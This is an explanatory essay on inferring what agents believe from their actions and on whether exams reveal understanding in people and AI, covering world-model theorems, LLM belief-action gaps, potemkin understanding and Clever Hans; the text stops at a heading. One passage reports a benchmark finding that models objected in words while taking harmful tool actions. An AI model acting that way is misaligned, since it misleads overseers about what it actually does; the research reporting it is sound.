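Suppose a robot has a faulty button that works on 70% of presses, and a tester wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour alone. The tester asks the robot either to step left and then have the button work at most k times in ten presses, or to step right and then have it work more than k times. The robot's first step shows which option it has chosen. The tester repeats the request with different values of k.

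| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The best first step changes from right to left at k = 7, so the probability the tester was looking for is 7 out of 10. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average. The tester's method is much like varying how bad it would be for Anna to get wet until she changes her mind about the umbrella.

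A weaker agent may switch too early or too late. At k = 6, stepping left gives a 35% chance of success, which is more than half of the 65% available from stepping right. An agent with δ = 0.5 could therefore choose either, and its switch could come anywhere from 6 to 8. More presses give a sharper estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

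√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with N presses has a depth of 2N + 1, because each press and each outcome counts as a sub-goal and the first step adds one more. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 with 25 presses (n = 51) and 0.053 with 100 presses (n = 201). Even an agent with a high failure rate reveals an accurate model if it can maintain that rate on deep enough goals.

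The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the last two assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one-half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two halves of every either-or goal could do at least half as well as the best agent, and its first step would reveal nothing.

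Real agents are unlikely to meet a standard that applies to every goal. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small world.

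The theorem also does not require agents to learn about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then with n = 201 and δ = 0.1 the permitted error is about 0.003, three times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the transition as impossible.

A purely short-sighted agent pursues only goals that its very next action must achieve. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would step left if left worked 99% of the time and right 2%, and also if the figures were 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this sort put no bounds on any single transition probability. Anna's umbrella decision is short-sighted too, and it reveals something only because we know how bad it would be for her to be wrong.

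The proof shows only that the policy "contains" the probabilities in the sense that someone with access to it could reconstruct them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the probabilities to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. A giant table listing the right first step for every either-or goal would also contain the probabilities, much as Block's machine contained sensible conversations.

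The method recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is competent in the actual world. If we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, including any mistaken beliefs. Savage's theorem requires stronger assumptions about consistency and doesn't connect beliefs to reality. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to fit probabilities and desires even to an agent that acts at random.

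### Why a log is not a test

Richens and colleagues choose which questions to put to the agent, whereas an ordinary log records only the situations that happened to arise, with whatever goals the agent had at the time. The robot might press its button thousands of times in a year without ever facing a choice between "at most seven" and "more than seven". Similarly, if Anna's diary showed that she wore a suit and took her umbrella every day for a month, we would learn that she put the chance of rain above 0.20, but not whether she put it at 0.25 or 0.95.

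The gaps in a log aren't random, either. A careful driver avoids icy roads, so the record of her driving contains little evidence about what she expects a car to do on ice. She may never skid because she understands skidding very well. A log can still be useful where the goal is clear and the stakes happened to vary, as they did on Anna's two mornings, but the observer has to find such cases, which a tester could create.

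Even a long list of apparently successful predictions can mislead. The chance of calling ten coin tosses in a row correctly is 1 in 1,024, but if 1,000 people try, there is a 62% chance that at least one will succeed, and that person may well get public attention. Longer records help, but chance still produces impressive ones. If 1,000 people each guess 100 coin tosses, about 28 will get 60 or more right. Separate actions may also depend on a single expectation. An investor who bought houses in ten towns before prices rose everywhere has arguably made only one correct prediction.

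Selection makes it harder to read past actions as records of predictions, because we tend to examine the records of people who did well. An old swindle exploits this. The swindler tells half of 1,024 people that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to the people who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh.

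Hindsight can distort people's memory even of predictions they stated explicitly. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The risk of hindsight bias is greater with actions, because there is no stated number to check. A man who sold his shares to pay the deposit on a house can look far-sighted if the market crashes a week later. To avoid this mistake, an observer should decide what each action implies before learning the outcome.

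Habit is a different problem, since a habitual action may not express any current expectation. Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put some of them off the pellets by making them ill after eating them. Of these, rats that had earned 100 pellets in training now pressed the lever less. Rats that had earned 500 pressed it much as before, even though they would no longer eat the pellets. Both groups had looked equally purposeful during training, and Adams could tell them apart only by changing the value of the outcome.

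### Infants and monkeys

Researchers who study infants and animals must rely on behaviour, and they have found it hard to interpret. Babies tend to look towards a place where they expect something to happen, so a glance can serve as a prediction. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) showed two-year-olds a film in which a woman watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. While she was facing away, the puppet removed the ball. A light and a sound then signalled that she was about to reach through one of two windows, each next to a box. Seventeen of the 20 children looked first at the window next to the box where she would wrongly think the ball was. The researchers concluded that the children had predicted her action from her false belief.

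Kampis and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 160 children in two places. Only about half of the children looked at the right window. About half also did so in an easier version, in which they could predict the woman's action without considering her beliefs. If two-year-olds don't reliably look ahead even when the prediction is simple, their glances are not a good record of their predictions, and the experiment can't show whether they understand false beliefs. Kampis and colleagues cautioned that their result didn't show that children this young lack this understanding.

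Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave four capuchin monkeys a transparent tube with a treat inside and a trap in the middle of its floor. A monkey could push the treat out with a stick, but if she pushed from the wrong end, the treat fell into the trap. One of the four learned to get the treat consistently. She may have foreseen what the stick would do, but she could also have succeeded by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the treat, without thinking about the trap.

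To find out, the researchers turned the tube over so that the trap was on top and harmless. The monkey went on using the farther end, and they concluded that she had been following the simple rule. Her behavior is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both ends now worked equally well and she lost nothing by carrying on as before. Silva and colleagues (2005) found that adult humans, who presumably understand that things fall into holes, also tended to avoid the trap when it could no longer catch anything.

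A better test includes cases where the rule fails. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) gave the original task to five chimpanzees, and two learned it. The researchers then moved the trap away from the middle, so that using the farther end would sometimes lose the treat. Both chimpanzees still succeeded, so they weren't relying on the distance rule, though they could have been using a slightly better one, such as pushing the treat away from the trap.

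### What language models say and what they do

A language model can state a belief and also act, so a tester can compare the two. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then showed them the market's probabilities and asked them to bet. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%. Even the most consistent model bet on the side favoured by its stated belief no more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Each model mostly chose the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed how it should value its winnings, so something fairly stable was guiding the bets, though apparently not the stated probability.

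Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a similar gap within single answers. They had Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. They told it to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. The model correctly calculated which button to choose 87% of the time. Even then, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

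Some apparent gaps between a model's reasoning and its actions come from poor measurement. A model deciding whether to call or raise a bet may mention both options in its reasoning, and a program that searches the text for the decision may pick the wrong one. According to *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), this error had inflated the reported rate of inconsistency roughly tenfold. When two models had to label their decisions explicitly, their actions contradicted the labels only 0.7% and 1.8% of the time.

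That explanation doesn't cover every case. *Lumen-bench* (2026) compares what models wrote in a safety test with the software tools they used. The benchmark's judge determined that in 8.57% of the 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words while taking the harmful action. The figure was about 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Three other models made no substantive tool calls.

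In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then tried to go that way. Three cases don't establish a rate, but the researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its answers about its surroundings was correct. The model therefore rarely switched moves as a result of correcting a mistake about the grid.

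Yamin and colleagues looked for gaps between models' stated probabilities and their decisions, without assuming anything about the models' preferences. They gave four models information about patients and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a disease and for a diagnosis. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, adding the diagnosis should not improve predictions of who is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, it did, so the models had in effect used information that their stated probabilities left out. The improvement was modest for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

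In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used reasoning much like that of the umbrella example. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening for kidney disease. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others. They might tell a model that it should act if the probability was above 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that it could win 4 points or lose 1. All three call for action above a 20% chance, the same threshold as when Anna wore her suit.

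For the strongest models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted most of the answers well, and the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Weaker models were more easily affected by wording, and often required a higher probability to act when the action was described as a bet. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports a closer match for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than for Llama 4 between stated beliefs and those inferred from the point at which a model's decision switches.

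These results suggest that the large gaps Pal and colleagues found depended partly on how capable the models were. But even a consistent model may not have one fixed belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same cases several times, and about half of the variation in the probabilities the models stated came from which line of reasoning they had followed. A model's answers generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A tester who wants to know what a model expected when it acted should therefore ask it at that point in its reasoning, since a fresh conversation may produce a different belief.

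## Why do exams work for people, and do they work for AI?

When a tester asks a random sample of questions, the score supports conclusions about other questions drawn in the same way. Teachers usually conclude much more. If a student correctly answers a dozen well-chosen questions about forces, her teacher will probably assume that she understands forces, including in situations that weren't on the exam. This is often reasonable, because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a fairly small number of ways, and a teacher who knows these misunderstandings can write questions that reveal them. Without such questions, students can pass much more easily without understanding the subject.

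### Wrong answers that match common beliefs

The best-known exam designed around common mistakes is the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics that requires no calculation. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) starts from the finding that students arrive at their first physics course with firm beliefs about motion, most of which conflict with Newton's laws. For example, many think that a moving object carries an internal push that gradually runs out, or that heavier objects fall faster. The test includes such beliefs among its wrong answers, and the paper lists 28 misconceptions with the answers that suggest each one. PhysPort's *Which mechanics research-based assessment should I use in my class?* describes the test as the first of its kind in physics to base its wrong answers on research into students' thinking.

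In one question, a large truck collides with a small car, and the student has to compare the forces the vehicles exert on each other.

| Answer | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck | A belief that greater mass means greater force |
| The truck exerts a force on the car, but the car exerts none on the truck | The same belief |
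| Neither exerts a force, and the car gets smashed because it is in the way | A belief that obstacles don't exert forces |
| The two forces are equal | An understanding of Newton's third law |

A fifth answer, that the car exerts more force, doesn't correspond to any misconception on the list.

Physics professors tended to find the questions too trivial to ask until they saw how badly their own students did. In regular high-school classes in Arizona, the average score rose from 27% before the physics course to 48% after it. A conventional course at Arizona State University raised the average from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and colleagues think a student needs about 80% to count as thinking in Newtonian terms, and even a regular class at Harvard averaged 77% after its course. Yet students with moderate scores on the inventory could do well on conventional physics tests and get good grades.

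Swackhamer also interviewed 20 students about their choices. They had firm reasons for most of them, and their explanations were very predictable from earlier interviews. Students who understood a concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students who didn't understand it fairly often chose the right answer for a wrong reason. For instance, most students correctly answered one question about combined forces, but the mistaken belief that the stronger force wins leads to the same answer. Hestenes and colleagues therefore treat any score below about 80% as an upper limit on how much a student understands. They add that students can memorise the answers to the inventory, in which case a high score shows very little about their understanding.

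### Solving problems without understanding them

The physicist Eric Mazur had taught an introductory course at Harvard for six years when he read about an earlier version of this test. Mazur (1997) recalls in *Peer Instruction* that he was sure his students would do better. When he gave them the test, one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things". The class did only slightly better on it than on a midterm exam that Mazur had thought far more difficult.

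To investigate, he began putting two questions about the same topic on each exam, a simple one about concepts and a harder one with numbers. In 1991, the simple one was about three identical light bulbs, A, B and C, connected in a row to a battery. Closing a switch gives the current a path around bulb C. Students had to say whether the brightness of the bulbs, the current from the battery and two other quantities would increase, decrease or stay the same.

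If each bulb has resistance R and the battery has voltage V, the current is V/3R while the switch is open. When the switch closes, bulb C goes out and only two bulbs resist the current, so the current rises to V/2R and those two bulbs get brighter. Over 40% of the students thought that the battery's current would stay the same and split in two at the junction. If that were true, bulb C would get dimmer and the other two wouldn't change. Mazur attributes a large cluster of scores of exactly 2 out of 10 to this belief, which makes sense, because each of the five parts was worth 2 points and the belief leads to the right answer about bulb C.

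For the harder question, students had to set up and solve two equations to find a current and a voltage in a circuit with two batteries and several resistors. They averaged 6.9 out of 10 on it and 4.9 on the question about the bulbs. About 39% did substantially worse on the bulb question than on the calculation, and only 9% did substantially worse on the calculation. Some students scored 10 on the calculation and zero on the bulb question. Mazur saw the same tendency with many other pairs of questions that semester and concluded that students had been memorising recipes for standard problems.

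More practice doesn't seem to close the gap. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students in Korea who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics but still had many of the well-known misconceptions. The number of problems they had solved correlated only weakly with how well they understood the concepts. Because the students guessed that number, which would weaken any correlation, it is more telling that they still had these misconceptions after so much practice.

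*Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* reports something similar for low-performing university students. The students watched a worked solution to a difficult rotation problem, then tried a matching calculation and a question about the ideas behind it. Success on one did not correlate with success on the other.

The gap also appears outside physics and among strong students. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Assessment of "Understanding"* (2008) describes a study in which advanced graduate students in mathematics and science education could all do long division, but most couldn't explain why it works. The essay suggests asking students to make up problems that illustrate a principle, tell real instances of it from false ones, correct a misuse of it, or explain it to a beginner. It adds that a student may understand a principle without managing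 all of these, but one who can do none of them almost certainly doesn't understand it.

### Benny's rules

Mazur's students had at least learned correct procedures. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old boy who passed his mathematics tests even though many of his procedures were wrong. Benny's school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), in which children worked alone through a sequence of exercises and tests. An aide marked each test against an answer key, and a child who scored at least 80% could move on. Benny had used the programme since second grade and was progressing faster than most of his classmates. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

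Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, and he wrote 1.2. His rule was to add the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 12, and then put in a decimal point. The rule turned 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all into 1.5. Benny knew this and saw nothing wrong with it.

To add two decimals, Benny first added them as whole numbers. He then counted the digits after the decimal points in the question and put that many after the point in his answer, so he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. He placed the point the same way when he multiplied, where the method is correct and gives, for example, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. On a test with eight multiplications and two additions, this rule would be enough for a score of 80%.

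When he scored below 80%, he could also pass by looking for a pattern in the correct answers and changing his own to fit it. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal and that the key accepted only one of them, so he concluded that an answer the aide marked wrong was probably a right answer in the wrong form. He agreed with Erlwanger that finding answers was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase". The aide returned his tests directly to him, so his teacher would have learned about his rules only if he had chosen to discuss them with her.

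Erlwanger concluded that mastering a programme's content and skills does not imply understanding. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, examined 311 references to the study and found that a quarter used it to show that correct answers don't imply understanding. Erlwanger's study shows that a good record can hide serious mistakes, but because it covers only one boy, it can't show how many other children got through the programme in the same way.

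Benny's mistakes were also consistent. He could explain his rules, and he didn't change his answers under questioning. So a single question such as 0.3 + 0.4 would have revealed a good deal, if someone had asked it and looked at what he wrote.

### Why a few questions can be enough

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account of why exams work for people, and use it to argue that the same exams may not work for AI. They treat a concept as a set of rules for deciding what counts as an instance. One of their examples is the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. An *interpretation* of this concept is a function f that classifies everything as either a haiku (1) or not (0). The one correct interpretation is f*.

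Someone might mistakenly believe that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. That belief is also an interpretation, and it produces the same error every time, one syllable too many in the middle line. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_h for the set of all interpretations that people might hold. They argue that F_h is small because people misunderstand concepts in structured and predictable ways.

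A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. In symbols, it is a minimal set S such that, for any f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people only ever interpret "haiku" in one of four ways, and a teacher has three poems to ask about. The table shows which poems someone with each interpretation would call a haiku.

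| Syllables in the poem | Correct rule | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | "17 syllables in three lines" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7-5-5 | no | no | yes | yes |

No single poem is enough, because at least one of the mistaken readers would judge it correctly. The first two aren't enough either, because someone who accepts any 17 syllables would judge both correctly. But the second and third poems form a keystone set. The 5-8-5 reader gets the second one wrong, the 17-syllable reader gets the third one wrong, and the reader who accepts any three lines gets both wrong. A teacher who asks about these two poems can tell whether a student understands haikus, unless the student guesses correctly by luck.

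This explains what was wrong with Benny's tests. Multiplication questions can't form a keystone set for decimals, because his rule for the decimal point gives the right answer to all of them. The pass mark was also too low, since a keystone set only works if the student has to get every question right. The inventory's question about combined forces has the same defect as the multiplication questions, because a common misconception also leads to the right answer.

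But Benny is also a problem for the theory. He told Erlwanger that fractions have "100 different kinds of rules", and a teacher would have had trouble predicting the ones he used. If many children invent rules as odd as his, F_h is larger than Mancoridis and colleagues suggest, and a reliable exam needs more questions. The Force Concept Inventory seems to fit their account better, since its writers knew from years of research which mistakes to expect.

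### Why the same exam may fail for AI

The argument depends on knowing which misunderstandings are possible. Suppose there are only 20 poems in the world. A reader can accept or reject each one as a haiku, so there are 2²⁰ possible interpretations of "haiku", or about a million. After the reader has judged two poems correctly, 262,144 interpretations remain, and only one is right. This hardly matters for people, because nobody holds most of the wrong interpretations. But if a system could hold any of them, the only keystone set would be all 20 poems.

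For example, a program that rejected every poem would judge the 5-8-5 and 7-5-5 poems correctly. So would a program that accepted only 5-7-5 poems without question marks. The teacher's two questions would catch neither program, because people don't make these mistakes and the teacher had no reason to test for them.

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of interpretations a large language model might hold, and they conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for language models if F_l = F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary. An exam would also work if AI systems had misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the exam.

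They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages. If a system passes a keystone set for a concept, any question about that concept that it still gets wrong is a *potemkin*. In their opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then failed to write a verse that rhymed this way, and when asked, it seemed to recognise that its words didn't rhyme. If a person could explain the scheme and hear that a line didn't fit, we would expect them to pick a different word.

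The argument matters because many AI benchmarks contain questions from exams for people, such as medical exams and the AP exams that American high-school students take for university credit. A high score on AP questions is good evidence that a model will do well on other AP questions, but people usually want to use the model for other tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the score supports conclusions about those tasks only if there are no potemkins.

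### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with a plan because of what one has already spent on it). The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that we trust people who can clearly define a haiku to understand haikus.

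Each model first defined every concept, and the researchers marked the definitions themselves. Then the models had to use the concepts in three ways.

The *classification* task tested whether a model could distinguish instances of a concept from non-instances. The literary examples included entries from recent poetry competitions, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Economics PhD students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, the researchers had three psychologists judge whether each of 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting showed a particular bias.

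In the *generation* task, a model had to produce an instance that met extra conditions. For example, it might have to use a literary technique in a text about friendship that included dialogue and the word "gravity". In the *editing* task, the model had to change something so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, for example by filling in a missing section of a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers calculated a *potemkin rate* from mistakes the models made in using concepts they had defined correctly.

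| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The error rate in the first row is easy to misread because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it. Someone who classified the examples by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time, so doubling gives guessing a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27% of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly. The doubling is legitimate, and the paper explains it, but it makes classification look like the models' worst task when they made fewer mistakes on it than on the other two. The researchers didn't double the rates for generation and editing because those tasks have no obvious guessing rate.

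The averages also combine very different results. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only about 9% of the game theory examples. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it tried to generate a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about a fifth of the time. Claude made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of the psychological biases. Each model generated only one example per concept, so a figure for one model in one domain may rest on about ten responses.

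Some of the generation tasks were also hard for reasons mostly unrelated to the concept. One required constructing a game in which each player has three options, no payoff appears twice, and an exact number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A person could fully understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake constructing such a game.

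### Is a definition enough for people?

The experiment counts as evidence of potemkins only if a correct definition is a keystone for people, and research on physics students gives good reason to doubt that it is. According to Mazur, all students can recite Newton's third law after a couple of months of physics, but many still believe that a truck hits a car harder than the car hits the truck. Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students in physics, and only two really understood why things float. About a third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object equals the weight of the fluid it displaces, but didn't know that this force comes from differences in pressure.

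So people can also state a principle correctly without understanding it. Asking for a definition is probably a better test of understanding for haikus, where the rule is most of what there is to know, than for Nash equilibria in game theory or for recognizing a bias in a stranger's Reddit post.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. So they ran a further analysis that required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked whether the model got all ten of a further set of classifications right. Adding questions to the keystone set improved the results only modestly. This check is useful, but its standard is demanding, since a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰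 ≈ 0.35).

Mancoridis and colleagues could have responded more directly by giving people the same tasks, but they didn't. They say that people who understood the concepts would not fail in the same ways, and they give examples of mistakes that seem to support this, but they chose the examples for that purpose. Without results from people, we can't tell how much of the 27% or the 40% is specific to AI. The Carnegie Foundation's essay suggests that the human figure wouldn't be zero, since even a student who understands a principle may not be able to do everything with it.

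The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to whether it could use the concept. It is weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways that people never do. It also doesn't directly test the exams that started the argument, because an AP exam has many questions, and few simply ask for a definition.

### Do the models contradict themselves?

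A model that can define a concept but not use it might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, like the person who thinks haikus run 5-8-5, or it might have no stable idea. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. A model with a consistent idea of slant rhyme should recognise its own slant rhymes, even if that idea is wrong.

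The average *incoherence* score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. The rate was about 32% for GPT-4o, about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the game theory concepts, Claude's agreement with its own examples was no better than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as misunderstanding. That seems right for GPT-4o and Claude, but incoherence explains much less about DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself only 2% of the time yet failed 52% of the editing tasks. The model may have had stable but mistaken ideas, or it may have made editing mistakes that had little to do with the concepts.

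Their last test was automatic. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. Whenever a model answered a question about a concept correctly, it had to write five more questions about that concept and answer them. The same model then graded each answer without being told whose it was. Because a model might mark every answer correct, it also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error and grade that. The researchers counted a potemkin each time the grade differed from the expected one.

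In one case, a Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two were third cousins. This answer was correct, because they share great-great-grandparents, but the model graded it as wrong.

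Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter. If the model rejects a wrong answer, it made a mistake when it answered, and if it rejects a right one, it made a mistake when it graded. Either way, it got something wrong about the concept. The test doesn't count cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, so the researchers regard the result as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. The average was 0.62, again doubled, so the grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time.

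This is less clearly a lower bound on *misunderstanding*. If a model is told to introduce a subtle error, fails to do so, and then correctly approves of the answer, the procedure still counts a potemkin. It would count a slip in arithmetic too. The procedure also treats one correct multiple-choice answer as the keystone, which is an even weaker standard than a definition. A student could easily get the question about second cousins right and then be confused by third cousins.

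The worst models also differ between the two automatic tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, yet they were among the three best models on the test based on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the more consistent models on the first test, with a disagreement rate under 5%, but the worst on the second, at 43%. If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, we would expect their results to agree more.

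### Newer models

All the models in the study were released by early 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026, though it should be fairly easy because Mancoridis and colleagues released their data. Until someone does, their figures are weak evidence of how often current models fail to use concepts that they can define. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the figures. Even if a new model got every task right, a tester would still need some reason to think that the exam could catch its remaining mistakes.

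An AI system can fail an exam question for a reason that the exam's designers didn't intend. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares three models with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion. Like the Force Concept Inventory, the test offers wrong answers that can reveal a misconception. The models received an English translation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 consistently got the first question wrong. The researchers traced this to the word "comoving" in the translation and ran the question again with "attached" instead. Someone who looked only at which wrong answer GPT-5.2 had chosen might have wrongly concluded that it had a misconception about motion.

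Language can also mislead testers about people. One of the two graduate students who fully understood the concepts in the Force Concept Inventory had missed several questions because of poor English. Hestenes and colleagues discovered this by interviewing the student for more than half an hour.

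## Can cues and memorised answers produce a high score?

Benny passed his mathematics tests with rules that were wrong but at least about numbers. A system can also answer correctly without using any idea about the subject. Something in the question may give the answer away, or the system may have seen the question before and memorised the answer.

### The horse that watched his questioner

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed able to count, add, read and name the day of the week for a given date. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with his hoof. An official commission found no trickery, and von Osten himself believed that Hans had these abilities.

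In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer, by holding up number cards that the questioner either had or hadn't seen. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness couldn't explain a difference between them. He then put large blinders on Hans and varied whether the horse could see a questioner who knew the answer.

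| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Questioner knew the number on the card | 98% of 42 |
| Nobody present knew the number | 8% of 49 |
| Blinders on, questioner in view | 89% of 56 |
| Blinders on, questioner out of view | 6% of 35 |

Hans was responding to small movements that people didn't know they were making. They leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

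Looser controls had misled earlier observers. With a smaller pair of blinders, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 in which he might have peered over the edge. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which gives a success rate of about 53% and looks like good evidence that Hans didn't need to see anyone. In another test, Hans gave the right weekday for four of 14 dates although the questioner didn't know the answers. His keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four.

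### How one word can give the answer away

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer within a test but not in the wider domain. The horse Clever Hans used the movements of the questioner's head. In a written test, the cue can be a single word.

Many language tests of the 2010s used a task called natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To build one large collection, SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write a second sentence for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker contradicted it by writing that she was not taking money for any of them. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, and workers did it often.

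Here is a made-up set of 200 pairs, with only two labels to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Second sentence | Contradiction | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 60 | 10 |
| Doesn't contain "not" | 40 | 90 |

A program that answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "not" gets 60 + 90 = 150 pairs right, or 75%, without reading the first sentence. Held-out pairs wouldn't expose this, because the same workers wrote them and used "not" in about the same way.

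A tester who suspects the cue can remove it by adding a second version of each pair, with the same second sentence but a new first sentence that reverses the label. The word "not" then appears 70 times with each label, and the program's score drops to 50%.

### Models that saw half the question

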